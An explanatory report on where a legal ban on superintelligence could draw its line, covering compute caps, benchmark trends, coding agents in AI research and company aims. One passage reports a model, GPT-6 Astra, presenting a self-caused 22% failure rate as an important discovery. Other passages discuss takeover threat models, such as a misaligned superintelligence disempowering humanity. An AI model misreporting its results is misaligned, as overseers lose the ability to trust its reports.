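# Where could a ban on superintelligence draw its legal line?

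## What would a ban on superintelligence need to define?

A ban on superintelligence would prohibit building artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of its supporters fear that people could not control such a system. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the idea had reached legislatures, with bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Any such law has to define what it forbids clearly enough for companies to obey it and officials to check that they do. This is difficult because companies improve AI gradually, and each step towards superintelligence also gives them a better product to sell.

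### How companies build an AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, translating and answering questions about tax, unlike a model that only reads X-rays. A model that counts as frontier AI this year may not count next year, as more capable models appear.

Engineers set up such a model as a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and let an automated process tune them, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt. In the first large training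 run, a language model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and the process slightly adjusts the weights after each error. The run uses thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure its size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Post-training is any further training after that first run. The company trains the model on examples of good answers, rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer, and gives it mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. This turns a text predictor into a usable assistant and can make it much more capable. Once the model is in use, every answer takes some computation, known as inference compute. Using more of it on a hard problem often improves the answer without any change to the model's weights.

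A lawmaker could draw a line before the first training run, during post-training, at release, or in use. At each of these points, though, it is hard to tell what the model can do. Scher and colleagues describe the inner machinery of these models as effectively opaque to human observers. An inspector can work out what a chemical plant will produce from its drawings, but nobody can yet work out everything a model can do from its weights, so people find out mostly by trying it.

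### What campaigners want to prohibit

People often confuse superintelligence (ASI, for "artificial superintelligence") with artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, while superintelligence far outperforms them. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to arrive first. They worry, in part, that an AGI able to do AI research could quickly produce much stronger successors, and their treaty aims to stop progress before anyone builds such an AGI. A ban on superintelligence may therefore have to cover weaker systems too.

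The best-known demand for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October 2025. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. By June 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

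In a single sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The word "developing" matters because the signatories object to making superintelligence as well as to selling it.

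The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, how much public buy-in is enough, or who would judge either condition. In a US poll that the institute published alongside the Statement, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A poll could measure public buy-in, but a legislature would probably not accept a campaign's own poll as sufficient evidence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, said the proposal was neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the Statement resembles the law on new medicines, which requires a manufacturer to show that a drug is safe before selling it. But a company would still need to know which of its projects require permission.

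A statute would have to settle that question, though a petition can leave it open. Small changes in wording also greatly change which systems count as superintelligence. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beats every living person at 70% of cognitive tasks and is mediocre at the rest would meet that definition but not the Statement's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, sets the threshold lower still, at systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI.

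A drafter has to settle how many tasks the machine must do better than people, which people it must beat, and by what margin. The drafter also has to decide whether "all humans" means each person working alone or people working together, since a firm of a thousand engineers can do things that no single engineer can. There is also no agreed list of cognitive tasks from which to calculate "most" or "essentially all".

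### Why the line has to come early

Many criminal laws can work by punishing harm after it happens. The police act on a murder after someone has died, and the prospect of punishment deters others. Lawyers might call the killing the trigger, meaning the fact that, once established, brings a legal prohibition or duty into force.

If the campaigners are right about the danger, a trigger of that kind comes too late for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, could permanently disempower humanity. They also expect the hardest control problems to appear only once systems are so capable that people could not recover from a failure. After such a failure, no court would be able to fine the company responsible. Someone who thinks engineers could simply switch off a badly behaved system has less reason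 to accept that the law must act before harm occurs, and might prefer ordinary liability, under which a company pays for damage it has caused. The case for acting early depends on the harm being irreversible, or at least far too large for any company to compensate for.

The second reason is that a prohibition guides people only if they can tell, when they act, whether they are breaking it. A company starting a training run chooses its chips, data and methods, but it cannot know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. A rule that says only "do not build superintelligence" therefore gives an engineer very little guidance at the start of a run.

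The usual remedy is a proxy, something measurable that the law uses in place of what lawmakers want to prevent. The draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but its inspectors would look for training runs above a fixed amount of compute and for certain kinds of research. A safety margin is the gap lawmakers deliberately leave between a legal limit and the point where they think danger begins. Scher and colleagues chose a wide one because they judge that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The drawback is that their limit would forbid new training on the scale of some models already public in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, although people could keep using existing models.

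### Rules, standards and two tests

A trigger for a ban must be administrable, meaning that companies can predict how it applies and officials can check it, at tolerable cost and before harm occurs. It must also apply to the projects that threaten people, and only those. Traffic law shows why these two aims are in tension.

A legislature that wants safe streets can set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour or require everyone to drive carefully. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty of care a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to determine beforehand that 50 is the right limit for the street. Standards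 take more work to follow and enforce, because drivers have to guess what a judge will consider careful and the judge has to reconstruct what happened. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends under a rule than under a standard, if they can easily find out what the rule requires.

The disadvantage of a fixed speed limit is that it doesn't exactly match the danger it is meant to prevent. It is overinclusive because it prohibits some harmless driving, such as doing 60 on a straight, empty road at dawn. It is also underinclusive, since a driver can do 45 past a school in thick fog without breaking it. A sensible judge applying a duty to drive carefully would classify both drivers correctly, but only after the journey was over.

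Lawmakers can improve a rule's fit by adding detail, such as one speed limit for dry roads, another for rain and a third outside schools. Kaplow treated the amount of detail as a separate question from when the law's content is decided, since a rule can be elaborate and a standard simple. A law on AI could therefore combine several measurements and still let a company know in advance whether it would be complying.

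A ban on superintelligence could take either form. Parliament might ban training any model that poses an unreasonable risk of escaping human control. That standard targets the danger directly, but a company can't be sure whether it has complied until a court decides. Parliament might instead set a rule that limits the number of operations used in training. A company can easily calculate whether it complies, but the rule would cover an enormous model that only forecasts the weather and exclude a smaller one whose designers had found a cleverer method. The Statement's definition is closer to a standard, because someone has to judge, task by task, whether the system outperforms everyone, and nobody can do that until the system exists.

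On cost alone, a standard might well suit frontier AI. Few companies train such models, so the expense of working out a precise rule would be spread over few cases. But a verdict after an irreversible disaster comes too late to prevent it, so a standard helps only if an official applies it to each project beforehand.

The literature on legal definitions sets out much the same requirements in more detail. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, takes up six requirements from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. A definition should be neither overinclusive nor underinclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The review adds that people should be able to tell whether a model falls under the definition before its release, and ideally before its development. Most of these requirements explain what makes a definition "administrable",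 while those on over- and underinclusion belong to the test of danger. Flexibility is needed because a proxy that fits well when the law is enacted may not fit for long.

US export controls in the 1990s show how quickly a legal threshold can stop serving its purpose. To keep powerful computers from adversaries, officials set the initial threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips kept getting faster, so officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The limit became both underinclusive and overinclusive. According to the review, the controls did less and less to stop adversaries from getting the computing power they needed, and they may have damaged national security by holding back American manufacturers.

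Other proxies fail because someone finds a way around them. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s aimed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space by banning states from placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile system that could carry nuclear warheads through space without technically putting them into orbit, so officials could still apply the treaty's wording, but it no longer covered the danger.

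### An unsettled vocabulary

Experts disagree about what the main terms mean, which makes a ban harder to define. The Institute for Law & AI's review found 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. Some terms, such as "superintelligence" and "AGI", describe the form a system takes. Others describe the technical route to advanced AI, its effects on society, or particular dangerous abilities. Writers use "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently, and often as if they were interchangeable.

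The word "superintelligence" can appear in the title of a law, but it is too vague to be a good trigger for a ban. The review rightly points out that environmental policy exists even though nobody has fixed the boundaries of "the environment". But environmental statutes seldom punish anyone for harming "the environment" in general. They rely on proxies, such as named pollutants and measured limits. Courts in many countries also read legal terms in their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists have in mind.

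The review's deeper objection to these definitions is that a system might have the particular abilities that threaten people without being generally intelligent. A model that was excellent at breaking into computers but poor at most other things would fall outside every definition of superintelligence given so far, except perhaps in a bill that lists dangerous abilities separately. People have also long treated "real" AGI as close but not yet here, whatever existing systems can do, and a company accused of building superintelligence would have a strong reason to encourage that habit.

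Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term includes everything in the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. That would seem to include email spam filters. Existing statutes keep their wording for now, but *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Until Congress adopts a definition, a bill that prohibited "super intelligence" without defining it would, as the executive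 branch uses the term, prohibit all AI covered by the existing statutory definition.

### The candidate triggers

Lawmakers could choose from several kinds of trigger for a ban. A definition by outcome would cover any system that reaches a stated level of ability relative to humans, or that could cause a stated disaster. A cap on training compute would forbid training runs above a fixed number of operations. Under a capability test, the ban would apply when a model succeeds at specified dangerous tasks in a structured trial. A threshold for autonomy or self-improvement would be based on how long a system can work without human direction, or on how far AI systems are designing and building their own successors. Lawmakers could also combine some of these triggers to select projects for closer review, and leave the final decision to a regulator.

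## Is there a sudden break between today's AI and superintelligence?

Test scores since 2023 show no point at which AI changed in kind. Such a point would make a legal line easier to draw, because lawmakers could ban whatever lay beyond it. The best models have improved fairly steadily, with one increase in pace in 2024, although results on a single test often make progress look sudden. A real break could still come, most plausibly if AI systems take over AI research. AI's effects on the world could also change suddenly without any break in its abilities.

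### Scores on single tests

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored in a fixed way. FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest, is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 6.3% of the Tier 4 problems and most of its rivals solved none, according to Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath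 Tier 4* (2026).

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning across many academic disciplines. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with software tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and its score is the share of results that judges consider at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5.

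Steady improvement can look like a sudden break in any of these results, because a benchmark only measures progress within a limited range of difficulty. Models too weak for the problems all score near zero, and models that find them easy all score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. If the problems are all about equally hard, the steep middle of the curve is short, and steadily improving models can get through it in months.

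### A broader measure

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models over longer periods. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores on it, and success on a harder benchmark counts as stronger evidence of ability. The units are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

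Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on this index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in nearly a straight line. The table below gives five models' scores on the index and on FrontierMath Tier 4. The intermediate Tier 4 scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

| Model and release date | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
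|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 6.3% | 146 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 13% | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 38% | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 88% (corrected version) | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% (corrected version) | 166 |

Between March and June 2026 the Tier 4 record rose by 50 percentage points, while the index rose by about four points. Part of the difference arose because Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems in June, which raised scores across the board. Leaked answers are a less likely explanation. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, had the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

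Epoch AI fitted its trend line to models released up to June 2026. Extended to mid-September, the line gives about 166, which is what GPT-6 Astra scored, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. So the model that exhausted Tier 4 was about as capable overall as expected from the earlier trend.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, produced an even steeper rise. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% when it launched, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%, but was only 11 points above Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index, less than a year's progress at the current rate. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its hidden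 reasoning from one step to the next. About 37 points of the apparent leap therefore depended on software outside the model.

Steady gains on the index can correspond to exponential growth in other measures. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete. If that relationship still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean that models could complete tasks about seven times as long each year.

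### The change of pace in 2024

The record does contain one break. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later scores. On three of the measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The reasoning models also started higher. On the index, their fitted line began nearly five points above the old trend, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

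The arrival of reasoning models would make a poor legal boundary. The first ones were much weaker than dozens of models released since, and nobody now regards them as close to superintelligence. They also did not depend on one invention that a statute could name. Within a few months, companies increased inference compute, trained models more heavily by rewarding correct answers, and taught them to write out their reasoning, and Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes.

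The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to train models by trial and reward. The fourth is WeirdML, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on it continued at its old pace, although there were few early scores to compare. Several curves that bend steadily upwards also fitted the data well, so the acceleration could have been gradual rather than a single break.

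### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden leaps before reasoning models existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In one example, versions of the language model GPT-3 could barely do simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, when they improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, a company could enlarge a harmless model and get a dangerous one without warning.

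Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these leaps to the choice of scoring method. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, which give no credit for nearly correct answers. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the improvement was gradual rather than sudden.

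A task with many steps can produce the same illusion. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the task is *p*<sup>50</sup>. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 60%. In the next table, each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before.

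| Model | Mistakes per 100 steps | Success on a 50-step task | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 8% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 28% | practically 0% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 73% | 4% |
| 6 | 0.31 | 86% | 21% |
| 7 | 0.16 | 92% | 46% |

The rate of improvement never changes, but someone who tests only the 50-step task will report a breakthrough around the third model, and someone who tests only the 500-step task will report one around the sixth. In real work, a mistake is usually less likely to ruin the result, because a model can detect it and go back. But the Remote Labor Index is still somewhat all-or-nothing, since a project counts only if the whole result is good enough.

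Some sudden jumps in ability have held up in later research. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models predicted text with their scores on particular tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when stronger models would manage it without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. This gives some warning, but companies have often increased compute by more than that from one generation to the next.

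Epoch's index can't settle the dispute, because an average hides sudden jumps in individual abilities. If a hundred abilities each appeared overnight but on different dates, their average would climb smoothly. For instance, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. A steady overall trend therefore offers only limited reassurance to someone worried about one ability, such as designing a pathogen.

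### Superhuman at some things and not at others

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers in which an AI model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 open mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) rates at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. No human mathematician has produced important results across so many fields at anything like that speed, so AI is already superhuman in this respect.

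Even within mathematics, today's AI can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. First Proof (2026), a project in which experts grade AI solutions to research problems, gave GPT-6 Astra ten problems and 24 hours. Astra solved seven, and a more elaborate system built on it solved nine. But the reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and they thought the AI systems' exposition was generally weak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. Astra solved 3% of them, and four other systems solved none.

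Office work shows a different pattern. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standard they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, which was to run a small experiment on other AI models, Astra set their word limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models. The following month, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard either.

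AI passes human ability one skill at a time, so when it counts as superintelligent depends on the definition. If a definition requires AI to outperform humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, the date depends on the skills AI is slowest to master, which may be as harmless as laying out a chart. If it requires only "most" tasks, the date depends on how finely someone divides the list. An AI that surpasses humans at mathematics will reach a majority sooner if algebra, geometry and number theory count as three tasks instead of one.

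### How a real break could happen

Gradual progress is no evidence that AI is near a ceiling, though some analysts in 2023 saw it as a reason to worry less. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that AI's effects were more evolutionary than revolutionary, and he doubted that existing statistical methods could ever reproduce the breadth of human intelligence. He also observed that scientists were still steering the discoveries credited to AI. That observation is out of date, because the systems in First Proof's trial worked without any human input. His description of progress as incremental has held up better.

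The best argument for a sudden break is that AI could set off a feedback loop once it can do AI research. Scher and colleagues fear that this loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

Such a loop could have a real threshold. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another round *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.9, the gains shrink each time and add up to ten times the first. If *r* is 0.99, they add up to a hundred times the first. Once *r* passes 1, each gain is larger than the last, and growth speeds up until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, holds it back. The value of *r* might rise gradually from 0.9 to 1.1 over several years of ordinary progress, but growth would switch from levelling off to accelerating along the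 way. This is the closest thing in AI to a freezing point. A physicist can calculate the equivalent figure for a lump of uranium before assembling it, but there is no agreed way to calculate *r* for an AI company.

The main reason to doubt a very fast loop is that AI may not speed up some parts of research, such as waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before, research becomes only ten times faster. This is a good objection while the slow part remains, but it gets much weaker as that part shrinks. If AI does 99% of the work instantly, research can become a hundred times faster.

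The public record shows no sign of a runaway so far. One of the curves Epoch AI tested was a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a definite date, roughly as a loop with *r* well above 1 would. Since late 2024, a straight line has described the index well enough. However, the index covers only models that companies have released, so it could miss the start of a feedback loop, which would begin with models they were still using internally.

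A break could also come from conflict. If AI systems disempowered humanity, as Scher and colleagues fear, they might do it on purpose, for example to stop people from building rival systems, or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Whether an AI system could do this depends as much on the people and institutions opposing it as on its own ability. The danger would fall if a government secured its power grid and rise if a company put its models in charge of more computers, but benchmark scores wouldn't reflect either change.

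### Gradual ability and sudden consequences

Gradual improvements in AI's abilities can have abrupt consequences. Hong and colleagues saw a small example at Epoch AI. They had planned to include making a basic chart among their tasks, but dropped it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. An employer has little reason to hand over a task while someone must check and repair every result. Once the results are reliably good enough, the employer has a strong reason to do so, which means a modest improvement around that point can change who does the work.

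If Epoch AI regretted the decision, it could go back to making its charts by hand. Supporters of a ban worry about irreversible thresholds, such as the point at which people could no longer switch off or defeat a hostile AI system. Nobody can safely find that point by crossing it, the way engineers often find a material's limit by loading samples until they break. Benchmark scores can't show where the point lies, and success in controlling weaker systems is only indirect evidence about stronger ones.

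The rate of progress gives an idea of how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose, for illustration, that experts agreed the danger began somewhere between 180 and 208 on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, that range covers two years of progress. A legislature that stopped development at 180 might forbid two years' worth of useful and harmless models, while one that waited until 200 might act more than a year too late.

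## Can the law separate superintelligence work from ordinary commercial AI?

Superintelligence and commercial AI involve largely the same work. Frontier companies use the same chips, staff and training runs for both, and many of the abilities that customers pay for would also help to build superintelligence. Lawmakers could forbid only projects that aim at superintelligence, but companies can easily change their stated aims. Lawmakers could instead permit only AI that remains a tool. That works well for narrow systems, such as the software in a self-driving car, but much less well for the general-purpose models that frontier companies sell.

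### From product to research tool

The overlap is easiest to see in coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act on a computer. Someone gives the agent a task in plain English, the model writes a command, and the software runs it and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. This continues until the program works or the agent stops without succeeding. OpenAI sells a coding agent called Codex, and Anthropic sells a rival, Claude Code.

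Nothing in the agent has to change when it moves from a customer's office to an AI laboratory, as these invented examples show.

| Skill | A customer's task | A task in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Work out why a shop's website rejects some cards | Work out why a training run keeps crashing |
| Watching a long process | Follow a bank's overnight transfers | Follow a training run and restart it if it fails |
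| Running experiments | Find which web page sells more shoes | Find which training method gives a better model |
| Cutting costs | Make a payroll program run on fewer servers | Train the same model on fewer chips |

OpenAI's researchers now rely heavily on such agents. By mid-August 2026, the research department was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents mostly wrote code in January, but by August they were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, and one team had stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance fell. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices. Agent use at OpenAI has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's calculation for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly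 every month*. The heaviest users have reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

The agents are also succeeding more often. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gave OpenAI's estimates for October. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A lawmaker therefore can't assume commercial agents will master ordinary business tasks first and AI research later.

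These agents are not yet automated researchers. OpenAI reported that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output. It cautioned that progress probably won't speed up as much as the figures for code and experiments imply. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would need the same abilities OpenAI sells in a coding agent.

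Anthropic described a similar change when it filed to go public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted its warning to investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Claude writes 90% of its own code.

A law could leave coding agents on sale and forbid companies from using them for AI research. Companies could keep the necessary records, since OpenAI has already sorted its agents' work into categories such as designing experiments, writing code and monitoring runs. But most of this work also serves customers. An agent that repairs a failing training run helps the company finish its next product, which may be better at AI research. Job titles are no more helpful, because OpenAI counts some people who build infrastructure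 or manage projects as researchers.

### What a misplaced line would affect

Anthropic's accounts indicate how much business lies close to any line. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September. The next quarter alone brought in about $17 billion, though the company still made a net loss (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). Coding is a large part of the business. In the second quarter, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) credited Claude Code with 54% of the enterprise coding market and $2.5 billion in recurring annual revenue, which has probably grown since.

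A ban on stronger models would not wipe out this revenue, because a law could let customers keep using existing models, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would. Companies are more exposed through the spending they have already committed to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, or about eleven times its annualised October revenue. The company presumably expects better models to pay for much of this, so a limit set too low would also hurt the firms that build and finance its data centres.

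OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill's threshold includes AGI, so if Brockman was right, the bill might cover a model that customers could already buy.

Companies can also move chips quickly from forbidden work to permitted work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips it assigned to one kind of training for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Its researchers moved to other models, whose share was already much larger and grew by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. One week at one company is weak evidence, but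 chips are expensive and no company wants to leave them idle. The episode suggests that a company can apply a rule to a single model within days, and that if a law closed a project called "superintelligence", the company would soon move its chips to a closely related project.

### Banning the purpose

Some companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team the same year under Mustafa Suleyman, who said it would pursue a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits and serves people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and announced that safe superintelligence would be its first product.

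Other companies describe their goals without using the word "superintelligence". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the same filing that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this.

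A ban that relied on stated aims would therefore cover a Meta team building a personal assistant, if the team called the assistant superintelligence, and might miss Anthropic. The word is also now poor evidence of a developer's aims. President Trump has told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so a contractor might use the term only to match its customer's paperwork.

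US regulators already apply a test of this kind to medical products. Whether a wristband counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for, so a maker can often avoid review by dropping the claim that it detects heart disease and selling it as a fitness gadget. The test still works fairly well because makers need the medical claim to sell to doctors. An AI company loses much less by dropping a label, since its customers pay for what the model can do.

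A company pursuing superintelligence may have to reveal that goal to attract investors and recruits. Safe Superintelligence had no product when it began, so it had to raise money on its stated goal. A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its business truthfully, and could not easily hide its central plan. A ban on pursuing superintelligence would make it harder to hire and raise money for that work, even if prosecutors rarely won a case. This is the best argument for such a law, though it applies mainly to companies with nothing else to sell.

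### Proving what a company intended

A prosecutor would need more than a slogan to convict a company, and how much more depends on the state of mind the law requires. The Model Penal Code (1962), an American model law that many states have drawn on, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Bans would differ greatly depending on whether they required purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

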